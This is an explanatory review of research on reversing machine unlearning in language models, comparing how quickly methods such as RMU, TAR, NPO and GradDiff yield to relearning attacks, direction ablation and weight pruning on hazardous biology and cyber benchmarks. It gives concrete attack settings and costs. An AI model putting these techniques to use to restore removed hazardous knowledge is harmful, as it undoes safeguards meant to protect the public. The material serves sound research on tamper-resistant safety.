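# Why some unlearning mechanisms are easier to undo than others

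## What does it mean to undo unlearning, and how is the cost measured?

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Developers first wanted it for privacy and copyright reasons, and more recently for safety. A language model trained on much of the internet may contain knowledge that would help someone attack a computer network or grow a pathogen, and its developer may want to remove that knowledge before release. Most of these techniques can be reversed with a modest amount of further training, which brings the lost answers back. The amount needed depends heavily on the technique.

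Reversibility matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that serves a model over the internet can add filters and monitor for misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch such filters off. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which the holder can also change.

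### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that define this function. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model.

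At each step of training, a program called an optimizer takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct text a low probability. It then shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. If it is too low, the model barely changes in the steps available, and if it is too high, the model stops working. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest training run, over an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is any shorter run afterwards on narrower data. Most unlearning, and most of what reverses it, is fine-tuning.

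Unlearning starts with two datasets. The forget set holds the material whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds material on which the model must keep working. Ideally, the unlearned model would match an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. For a large model, training an oracle costs as much as training the original again, which is why people use unlearning instead. At small scale, researchers can train an oracle and use it as the standard for real removal.

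### Four families of methods

Representation scrambling trains the model to move its activations on forget data towards noise or away from their original values. The best-known example is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector while keeping activations on retain text close to their original values.

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training update, so each step lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget data. Without a limit, this can severely damage the model, so many researchers prefer a bounded variant called negative preference optimization (NPO), whose updates shrink once that probability is low.

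In meta-learned tamper resistance, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. The usual example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

In weight removal, the developer finds the weights that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data, then sets them to zero or cuts them out.

*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides unlearning methods differently, with a separate class for those that estimate how much particular training examples influenced the model and then try to reverse that influence.

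### Relearning attacks

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model further to bring back the removed knowledge. The attacker may train on forget data, retain data, or data unrelated to either. Only the forget data contains the missing facts, so one might expect only that data to work.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tried to undo unlearning by training models on forget data, retain data or a mixture of the two. They used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, and scored each model by extraction strength, which measures how readily it reproduces the forgotten text. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.105 after unlearning with RMU. Training on forget data raised its score to 0.420, training on retain data alone raised it to 0.412, and training on the mixture raised it to 0.742. A comparison model that had never seen the forget data stayed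 between 0.063 and 0.081 under the same three attacks. The retain data closely resemble the forget data (both describe invented authors in the same format), so this result does not yet show that training on unrelated data would also undo unlearning.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on unrelated data restores unlearned knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that training on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, brought back the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models, all of which had scored 0% on the forget set beforehand. In contrast, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small controlled model in which an edit had suppressed a memorised secret. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain left the probability of the secret below 0.0026, while a single step on the secret itself raised it above 0.90.

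### Counting steps, examples and compute

Researchers measure the resources an attack needs in training steps, number of examples, or compute, which is processor time and can be converted into money. An attack can need little by one measure and a lot by another. For example, an attacker with only fifty documents can train on them many times, which uses few examples but many steps.

One way to compare unlearning methods is to fix the attack budget and measure how much knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 forget documents, five passes over them and at most 500 steps for every model. It keeps the budget small so that recovery reflects how easily the behaviour returns rather than how much compute the attacker used. Testing at a single budget ranks the methods but doesn't show what a stronger attacker could do.

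The other way is to fix the target and count the steps to recovery. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give this a formal definition, the loss hitting time:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{t \in \{0,1,2,\dots\} : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of the attack, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the attacker's data, and $\epsilon$ for the threshold that counts as success. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}$ is an average over the attack's randomness. If the average loss is 2.1, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5 at steps 0 to 3 and the threshold is 1, the hitting time is 2. If the average loss never reaches the threshold, the hitting time is infinite.

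The symbol $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the attack protocol, which specifies the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the step size, and how the attacker samples the data. A hitting time therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and the choice of attack can outweigh every other factor. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked an RMU model and scored it on the biology part of WMDP. This multiple-choice benchmark uses proxy questions for hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. At a learning rate of 0.00003 the model was back at 65% after about 23 steps, while at 0.000001 it had reached only 56% after 510 steps. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues define robustness against a family of attacks by the fastest attack in it. They count any preparation of the weights before training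 as a separate cost.

Recovery figures also need a check on the model's general health, because collapse, or general damage that lowers every score, can look like resistance. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent cut the one-billion-parameter model's general utility score to 0.199, against 0.596 for the comparison model. Training that model on forget data raised extraction strength only to 0.153, but utility was still at 0.359. When retain data was added to the attack, utility returned to 0.598 and extraction strength rose to 0.401. A damaged model can also relearn quickly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models unlearned with a method called SCRUB relearned the forget data within four or five passes while scoring 0% on everything they should have retained.

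### The held-out relearning test

Without a baseline, the hitting time also does not show whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it again, because it is defined by loss on the data the attacker trains on. If an unlearned model answers correctly after 40 steps on the forget set, the training may have uncovered answers that were still in the weights, or it may have taught them afresh.

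Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. They start from a strict idea of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, then the unlearned weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a large model, so the test estimates it through an attack:

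1. Collect facts that share very little information, so that knowing all but one of them is no help in guessing the last.
2. Split them at random into two parts, T and V, and apply unlearning to both.
3. Train the unlearned model on T only.
4. Score it on V.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,000 four-choice questions, 800 in T and 200 in V, and the original model gets 90% right. Two developers each apply unlearning to a copy of the model, producing models A and B. Model A no longer produces the answers but still has them in its weights, while unlearning has removed them from model B's weights.

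| Invented scores | Model A (hidden) | Model B (erased) |
|---|---|---|
| T and V after unlearning | 25% | 25% |
| T after training on T | 98% | 98% |
| V after training on T | 80% | 25% |

Only the last row distinguishes the models. Both appear not to know the facts after unlearning, and both do well on T after the attack because the attacker has just supplied the answers to T. The attacker never showed either model anything about V, and a model guessing at 200 questions would get about 50 right, give or take six. Model A gets 160, so those answers must have come from its weights. Training on T undid some general tendency not to answer, which made the facts in V accessible again too.

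The argument fails if T reveals answers to questions in V, as might happen when two questions concern the same piece of software. To reduce this risk, Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biology and cyber questions of WMDP to 785, deleting near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. They also used Years (20th-century events and their dates), MMLU (a general-knowledge benchmark, grouped into broad subjects), and Random Birthdays (made-up people whose birth years the model learned through fine-tuning before unlearning them).

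Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned from plain prose and attacked with multiple-choice questions, 628 in T and 157 in V, so that a change of format could not explain a low score. They tried six learning rates and kept the best for the attacker. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's score on V after the attack, divided by the original model's score on V after the same training. On the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method, among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they strengthened RMU on Years until retain accuracy had fallen to 25%, the attack still restored most of the forgotten dates.

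The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attacker's success because it does not subtract correct guesses. Model B in the invented example would score 25/90, or 28%, even with nothing left to recover. On Random Birthdays, the one exception, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on T, and it got at most 31.2% on V. If the original model was close to perfect, a recovery rate under 35% is about what a model that never knew the birthdays would get. (An earlier version of the dataset contained duplicate names, and with it the facts had seemed recoverable. A reviewer's question led to the correction.) Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If they are right, benchmarks such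 as TOFU, which also rely on facts added by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

For a second, opposite control, they built a model in which the birthdays had to survive unlearning, by teaching the facts with the later layers frozen and then unlearning them with the earlier layers frozen. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. This shows that the test can find knowledge known to be present, but it could still miss some. If a method hid every fact by a separate mechanism, training on T might not restore any of the facts in V, so a low score is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high score is that it remains. The test also suits facts better than skills, since it is hard to divide an ability like programming into two parts that share nothing.

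Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) still use this protocol in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applying it to Llama-3.1-8B with 80% of the facts in T. On the cyber questions from the reduced WMDP, RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the attack raised it back to 54.6%. With their own best combination of methods, the attack raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%. The 2024 result therefore still holds for RMU about as firmly as before, but not for every method now available.

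### Finding knowledge without retraining

Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge without changing the weights. One way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from the model's activations. In the experiment with the suppressed secret, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that a probe had perfect accuracy on the edited model even though the model no longer produced the secret. Researchers can conclude much less from a failed probe. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models, even though people can extract the answers from these models with the right prompts.

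In linear recovery, someone adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it runs, or removes one, and checks whether the answers return. If hundreds of separate facts return, the direction is unlikely to have retaught them, because a single direction can hold little information.

### What an attack costs in time and money

Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200 for 10,000 steps on Deep Ignorance, a model of roughly seven billion parameters whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. For the related problem of training away a model's safety behaviour, *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that the attack takes 1.00 to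 1.83 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 500 to 2,560 hours to produce a comparably harmful model from a pretrained base.

These are rough numbers for small models, and how they grow with model size is poorly understood. They also leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of suitable data, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. At $200 for 10,000 steps, each step costs two cents, so a method that can be undone in 30 steps costs the attacker 60 cents, and one that takes 3,000 steps costs $60. Neither amount would stop a determined attacker, so at this scale a step count is more useful as evidence of what a method did to the weights than as a measure of protection.

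## Which methods are undone fastest under the same attack?

ELM and representation rerouting take the fewest steps to reverse, about 23 at a typical learning rate, while TAR and GradDiff take the most, about 70. These counts come from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, in which Rosati and colleagues ran the same relearning attack on nine unlearned models of about eight billion parameters each.

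*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, with extra loss terms that protect its other knowledge and its fluency. Representation rerouting turns the activations on forget text perpendicular to their original direction, while RepNoise pushes them towards random noise. GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

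### Steps to recovery at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues trained all the weights of each model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested it on another 255. They stopped a run when the model passed 60%, when its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) doubled, or after 510 steps, three passes over the questions. The table gives the average number of steps to 60% over three runs, with learning rates in millionths, so 10 means 0.00001.

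| Model | Score before attack | Rate 1 | Rate 5 | Rate 8 | Rate 10 | Rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 or more | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
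| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 or more | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Original model, no unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Deep Ignorance (different base model) | 40.8% | not run | not run | not run | over 510 | 126 |

Two variants of NPO, left out of the table, took 40 and 43 steps at rate 10.

The original model scores only 48%, so it needs 20 steps at rate 10 to reach the 60% target even though it has had no unlearning. Part of that training presumably teaches the model to handle this kind of question. Subtracting those 20 steps gives a rough estimate of the steps needed to undo the unlearning itself: about 3 for ELM and representation rerouting, 10 for RMU, 20 for NPO, and 46 to 50 for TAR and GradDiff. The estimate is rough because Rosati and colleagues downloaded models that other groups had released, and they name the base as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct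 in another. The original model in the table may therefore not be the exact model that every other one was built from.

Most methods look resistant at the lowest learning rate. TAR rose from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, and a developer who tested only at that rate might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. At a rate of 5, the same model passed 60% after 126 steps, and at a rate of 10, it did so after 66 steps. At rates of 8 and above, the gaps between methods shrink from hundreds of steps to tens.

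TAR also does no better than GradDiff, although TAR was designed to withstand this kind of attack and GradDiff was not. TAR was slightly faster to reverse at rates 8 and 10 and slightly slower at rate 30, where step counts varied by 17 to 25 between runs.

A difference of ten steps between methods means little. The counts are averages of multiples of ten, so 23 is probably the average of two runs of 20 steps and one of 30. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the ELM model again for another experiment, the count at rate 30 was 33 instead of 20. But the gap between representation rerouting and TAR is too large to attribute to chance. The order also stayed the same with a different optimizer, Sophia, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. With Sophia, the counts at rate 5 were 36 for representation rerouting, 46 for RMU, 60 for NPO, 73 for GradDiff and 86 for TAR.

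Some of the improvement may be new learning rather than recovery, because the test questions don't cleanly separate the two. The 1,020 and 255 questions together make up roughly all of WMDP's biology section, so they probably include the near-duplicates that Deeb and Roger removed for their held-out test. Any new learning would help the attack on every model, though.

Deep Ignorance, the model pretrained on filtered data, doesn't belong in the ranking because it differs from the other models in much more than what it doesn't know. Rosati and colleagues didn't attack it at rates below 10 because even its unfiltered counterpart barely learns at those rates. They tested no weight-removal methods, so the table doesn't include them, but other studies have compared those methods separately.

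### Recovery in a single step

An earlier comparison found that some models recover even faster. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried eleven attacks, five that work through the prompt and six that alter the model's weights or activations.

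They report that fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 16 steps, but only five of their nine fine-tuning set-ups ran for 16 steps or fewer. The other four ran for 25 to 50. In the shortest, one step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A single update on harmless text can hardly have taught the models the answers, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

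The steps here and in the first table differ in size. Che and colleagues used 64 passages and a learning rate of 0.00005 in that one update, while Rosati and colleagues used six questions per step and lower learning rates. One step in Che's study therefore uses about as many examples as eleven in Rosati's.

Resistance to prompts was a poor predictor of resistance to training. The best prompt attack raised the representation rerouting model's score only from 26% to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Tampering raised ELM's score from 24% to 71% and RMU's from 26% to 57%. RMU recovered less than the other two under this fixed set of attacks, even though it needed only a few more steps than they did in the later test.

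TAR was the exception. Only one of the nine fine-tuning set-ups raised its score by more than 10 points, and its best score after tampering was 36%. But the TAR model could barely write. On MT-Bench, which grades long answers and so measures fluency as well as knowledge, it scored 0.12 out of 1, against 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues build this kind of damage into an unlearning score:

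$$S = \frac{(W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}) - (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})}{W_{\text{before}} - 0.25}$$

Here $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests (half of it MT-Bench), and 0.25 is the score from guessing. Representation rerouting lowered $W$ by 0.44 and $U$ by 0.01, so its score is 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered $W$ by 0.42 and $U$ by 0.38, so its score is 0.04/0.45, or 0.09. Che and colleagues conclude that TAR's resistance is unremarkable because the model had lost most of its usefulness along with its biology knowledge.

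Damage can't be the whole explanation, though. The GradDiff model was just as broken, with 0.13 on MT-Bench, and the best attack still raised it from 25% to 67%. The length of the attack may explain some of the difference. The fine-tuning set-ups ran for at most 50 steps, while undoing TAR took about 66 in the later test, even at the learning rates that suited the attacker best.

The two slowest models in the first table are probably these same two damaged ones, because Rosati and colleagues took their models from two public collections, one of them released by Che and colleagues. *RippleBench* (2025), which measures how far unlearning spreads to other topics, likewise found that TAR and GradDiff caused the largest losses on distant subjects, while representation rerouting stayed near the original model's accuracy. Some of the 70 steps may therefore have gone into repairing the model in general.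 The perplexity limit wouldn't have shown this, because it is relative to each model's perplexity before the attack, which is already high in a damaged model.

### How collapse imitates resistance

Collapse can distort a whole ranking of methods, because general damage to a model can be mistaken for resistance. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Danial Ataee and Peter Triantafillou attacked eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the same small budget of about 65 steps each. RMU regained an average of 27 percentage points across biology and cyber questions, NPO 16, and DPO (a method that trains the model to prefer alternative answers) 6. Gradient ascent regained nothing and GradDiff almost nothing. Ranking these five methods by points regained would make gradient ascent look the most robust.

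The scores behind those gains tell a different story. General knowledge here means the MMLU subjects that are not close to the forgotten topics.

| Model | Biology, before and after attack | General knowledge, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| RSV | 70.5%, 70.5% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| DPO | 64.1%, 69.8% | 64.1%, 65.7% |
| NPO | 52.9%, 69.4% | 62.9%, 64.7% |
| RMU | 32.9%, 69.4% | 64.7%, 64.6% |
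| Gradient ascent | 24.7%, 24.7% | 26.8%, 28.7% |
| GradDiff | 24.7%, 27.2% | 24.0%, 25.7% |

The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on general knowledge. A small gain after the attack can mean three things. RSV, another unlearning method, gained nothing because it had removed no knowledge in this run. DPO had removed some, but too little for a large gain. Gradient ascent and GradDiff gained little because their models were guessing on every question, both before and after the attack. These two models got the same number of biology questions right (314 of 1,273) and the same number of cyber questions right (528 of 1,987), which is what we would expect if both answered every question with the same letter.

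Among the models that still worked, the apparent differences in robustness on biology disappear. RMU gained more than NPO (36.5 points versus 16.5) because it started lower, but both ended at 69.4%, almost the same as the original model.

A collapsed model doesn't necessarily stay collapsed, either. Ataee and Triantafillou also used gradient ascent on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and its general score fell to 26.3%. The same attack then restored 17 points on the forgotten subjects. The zero for Llama therefore comes from one damaged model under one small attack, and it doesn't show that gradient ascent erased anything.

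They also propose a way to detect collapse by measuring how sensitive the loss on a given body of text is to each weight, and comparing these sensitivities between the original and the unlearned model. With RMU, the sensitivities changed by 7% on the forget text and 0.2% on Wikipedia text. With gradient ascent, they changed by 4% on the forget text and 15% on Wikipedia text, which the unlearning should have left alone.

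Across the eleven models, a larger change on forget text went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). That correlation comes largely from the three models that had barely changed and so had nothing to regain. Among the five that had changed without collapsing, DPO had the largest change on forget text and the smallest recovery. The size of the change is more useful for detecting general damage than for predicting how easily knowledge will return.

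### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would sweep the learning rate separately for each model and compare results at the rate that works best for the attacker. Rosati and colleagues did this, while Ataee and Triantafillou used a single rate. The length of the attack matters too, because accuracy can peak and then fall. Xiao and colleagues therefore smooth the accuracy curve and report its highest point instead of the last score.

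The models should also start with the same score on the forgotten material. In Rosati and colleagues' test, starting scores ranged from 20% to 34%. This probably didn't cause the ranking, since ELM started lowest and was still among the fastest to recover, but it makes differences of a few steps hard to interpret. The number of points regained depends even more on the starting score, as seen with RMU and NPO.

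Matching general ability is harder, because methods that reach the same forget score differ in how much they damage the model. One solution is to stop each method at the same loss of general ability, then compare how much knowledge an attack restores. Xiao and colleagues limit the loss on general text, but they set a different limit for each method, so their models may not be equally damaged when the attack begins. Researchers should also test general ability after the attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests, measures both how harmful a model has become after tampering and how capable it remains.

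A model could pass all of these checks and still relearn slowly only because it learns everything slowly. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) controls for this by measuring both how much forgotten knowledge returns and how well the unlearned model learns an unrelated task. Adding the paper's proposed training stage to RMU reduced recovery on WMDP and improved learning on a news dataset, so a general resistance to training can't explain the lower recovery in that case.

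## Why is representation scrambling cheap to reverse?

Representation scrambling is easy to reverse because it leaves most of the forgotten knowledge in the model. According to the leading explanation, the model learns to detect the content it is meant to forget and then disturbs its own activations, which stops the later layers from using the knowledge they store. Those layers are largely unchanged, so they work again once an attacker removes the disturbance. Most of the evidence comes from RMU.

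### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the activations it receives, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed RMU to alter the residual stream at one chosen layer:

1. Choose a layer in the lower part of the stack, and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
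2. Draw a random vector of length 1 and choose a scale. Their product is the target, and it stays the same throughout training.
3. On forget text, penalise the distance between the layer's activations and the target.
4. On retain text, penalise the distance between the layer's activations and those of the frozen copy.
5. Train the chosen layer and the two below it to reduce both penalties.

In symbols, the two losses and their sum are:

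$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

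Here $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations for token $t$ in the model being trained and in the frozen copy, $\mathbf{u}$ is the random vector, $c$ is the scale, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training preserves the model's activations on retain text.

Suppose the layer had two activations instead of thousands. For one token of forget text, they are (1, 2), the random vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the scale is 10. The target is then (6, 8), and the squared distance to it is 25 + 36 = 61. Training changes the weights until the activations are close to (6, 8). The activations are then more than four times as long as before, and nearly the same for every token of forget text, whatever the token means. Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such long activations.

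Very different vector directions can lower the score by similar amounts. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang and colleagues tried a variant that adds the scaled vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. On Zephyr, a random direction lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a direction linked to truthful answers lowered it to 28.2%. But the direction has to stay fixed. They argue that if it changed at every step, the updates would pull the activations in unrelated directions and leave them near where they started.

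RMU works well by the usual tests. Li and colleagues report that it lowered Zephyr's score on the biology part of WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the MMLU score fell by one point. The side effects were concentrated in neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security, which makes sense because the retain set was general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing documents, but RMU worked better without them, because training on retain data close to the forget topic can restore the forgotten material.

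The public version of RMU changes only about 2.4% of Zephyr's weights. Zephyr has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and RMU applies the loss to the output of layer 7. Training therefore changes only layers 5, 6 and 7, and within those only the matrices that produce the output of each layer's feed-forward block. Layers 8 to 31 are identical to the original. In the original model, the correct answers to WMDP questions first become readable from the activations at around layer 19, so the layers where the answers form are unchanged.

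Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU works less well when applied at later layers. This is probably because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a target much larger than the activations at layer 7 may be too small at later layers. Their adaptive version of RMU works at most layers.

### Representation rerouting and representation noising

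Representation rerouting needs no random vector and no scale. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed it to stop models from producing harmful answers, and other researchers later used it for unlearning. Its loss on forget text compares the new activations with the old ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a_{\text{new}} \cdot a_{\text{old}}}{\lVert a_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{old}}\rVert}\right)$$

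The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the old activations are (1, 2), then new activations of (2, 1) give a loss of 0.8, while (2, −1) give a loss of 0. The length of the vector doesn't need to change. A retain loss like RMU's keeps other activations close to their old values. At the start of training, all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

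Rerouting changes more layers than RMU does. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) follows a set-up in which training adds small adapter matrices to layers 0 to 20 and measures the loss at layers 10 and 20. In a 32-layer model, this would leave the top eleven layers unchanged.

Representation noising (RepNoise) applies its loss at every layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed it to stop attackers from training away a model's safety behaviour. Its loss has three parts:

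$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model working. The second measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The third is the loss on harmful text, and its minus sign makes training increase it, as in gradient ascent. RepNoise therefore combines scrambling with gradient ascent.

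RepNoise was meant to act deeper in the model than other defences, which Rosati and colleagues suspected fail because they act only near the output and leave harmful information intact in earlier layers. To test this, they froze some layers while applying RepNoise to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then trained the model on harmful answers. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the harmfulness score rose to between 0.72 and 0.73 in all three attacks, so the defence had no effect. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, the score stayed between 0.10 and 0.13, about the same as with no layers frozen.

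So RepNoise also gets most of its effect from the lower layers, and the top third of the model hardly needs to change. Changing more layers didn't help much against relearning on WMDP either. At matched learning rates, RepNoise took about as many steps to reverse as RMU, which changes only three layers. This is a problem for any explanation that relies entirely on the later layers being untouched. But Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings, that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it, and that it fails when the attacker's data differ somewhat from the defender's, so the version tested on WMDP may have been weak.

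### The detector and the disturbance

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared Zephyr's activations before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, just above the layers that RMU had changed. The RMU model's activations also had a much larger norm there, and its answers were gibberish. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU mostly trains the model to inject a large "junk" vector into the residual stream on hazardous prompts and to add nothing on others.

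If so, blocking the junk should restore the answers. They estimated its direction separately for biology and cyber, using the average difference between the two models' activations on hazardous prompts, and then prevented the unlearned model from writing anything along those two directions. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% on the cyber questions. Blocking two directions adds no knowledge, so the knowledge behind the recovered accuracy must have survived RMU.

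The detector is the other half of the explanation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as behaving like a switch that, once set off by certain keywords, distorts the activations of every later token in the prompt. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set can make the model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. It compares such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue.

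The detector seems to use the model's knowledge of the topic. A blog post on the site duahaulaplanh, based on an undergraduate thesis, reports that an RMU version of Gemma-2-2B builds its junk direction from features of the hazardous topic learned in pretraining. If so, RMU depends on the model still recognising the topic it was trained to unlearn.

An attacker can break this mechanism either by stopping the detector from responding or by stopping the disturbance from reaching the later layers. Neither requires teaching the model anything about biology.

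### How Łucki and colleagues recovered the answers

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning differs in kind from ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. They used three versions of Zephyr: the public RMU model, one they unlearned with NPO plus a retain loss, and one they trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. They then tried several ways of recovering the answers, mostly choosing methods that could add little or no new knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

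| Intervention | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 10 retain examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Training on 5 forget examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Cutting out a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text in front of the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

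The ten retain examples came from the harmless biology documents that Li and colleagues had set aside. Training made three passes over them, one example at a time, for about 30 updates. This restored nearly all the accuracy the RMU model had lost and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered fully.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some tests of this kind give the model substantial new information, which can make successful unlearning look like failure. This concern partly applies to training on forget data, although five examples could hardly supply the answers to 1,273 questions, but it doesn't apply to removing directions or weights, since neither adds data.

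The result of deleting weights fits this explanation especially well. Łucki and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights responsible for the lost accuracy. In the RMU model, that set was 0.9% of all weights, and deleting it raised the score by 24 points. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, deleting more of the model should not have brought it back. In the NPO model, the set was larger, at 2.0% of all weights, and deleting it raised the score by only 11 points.

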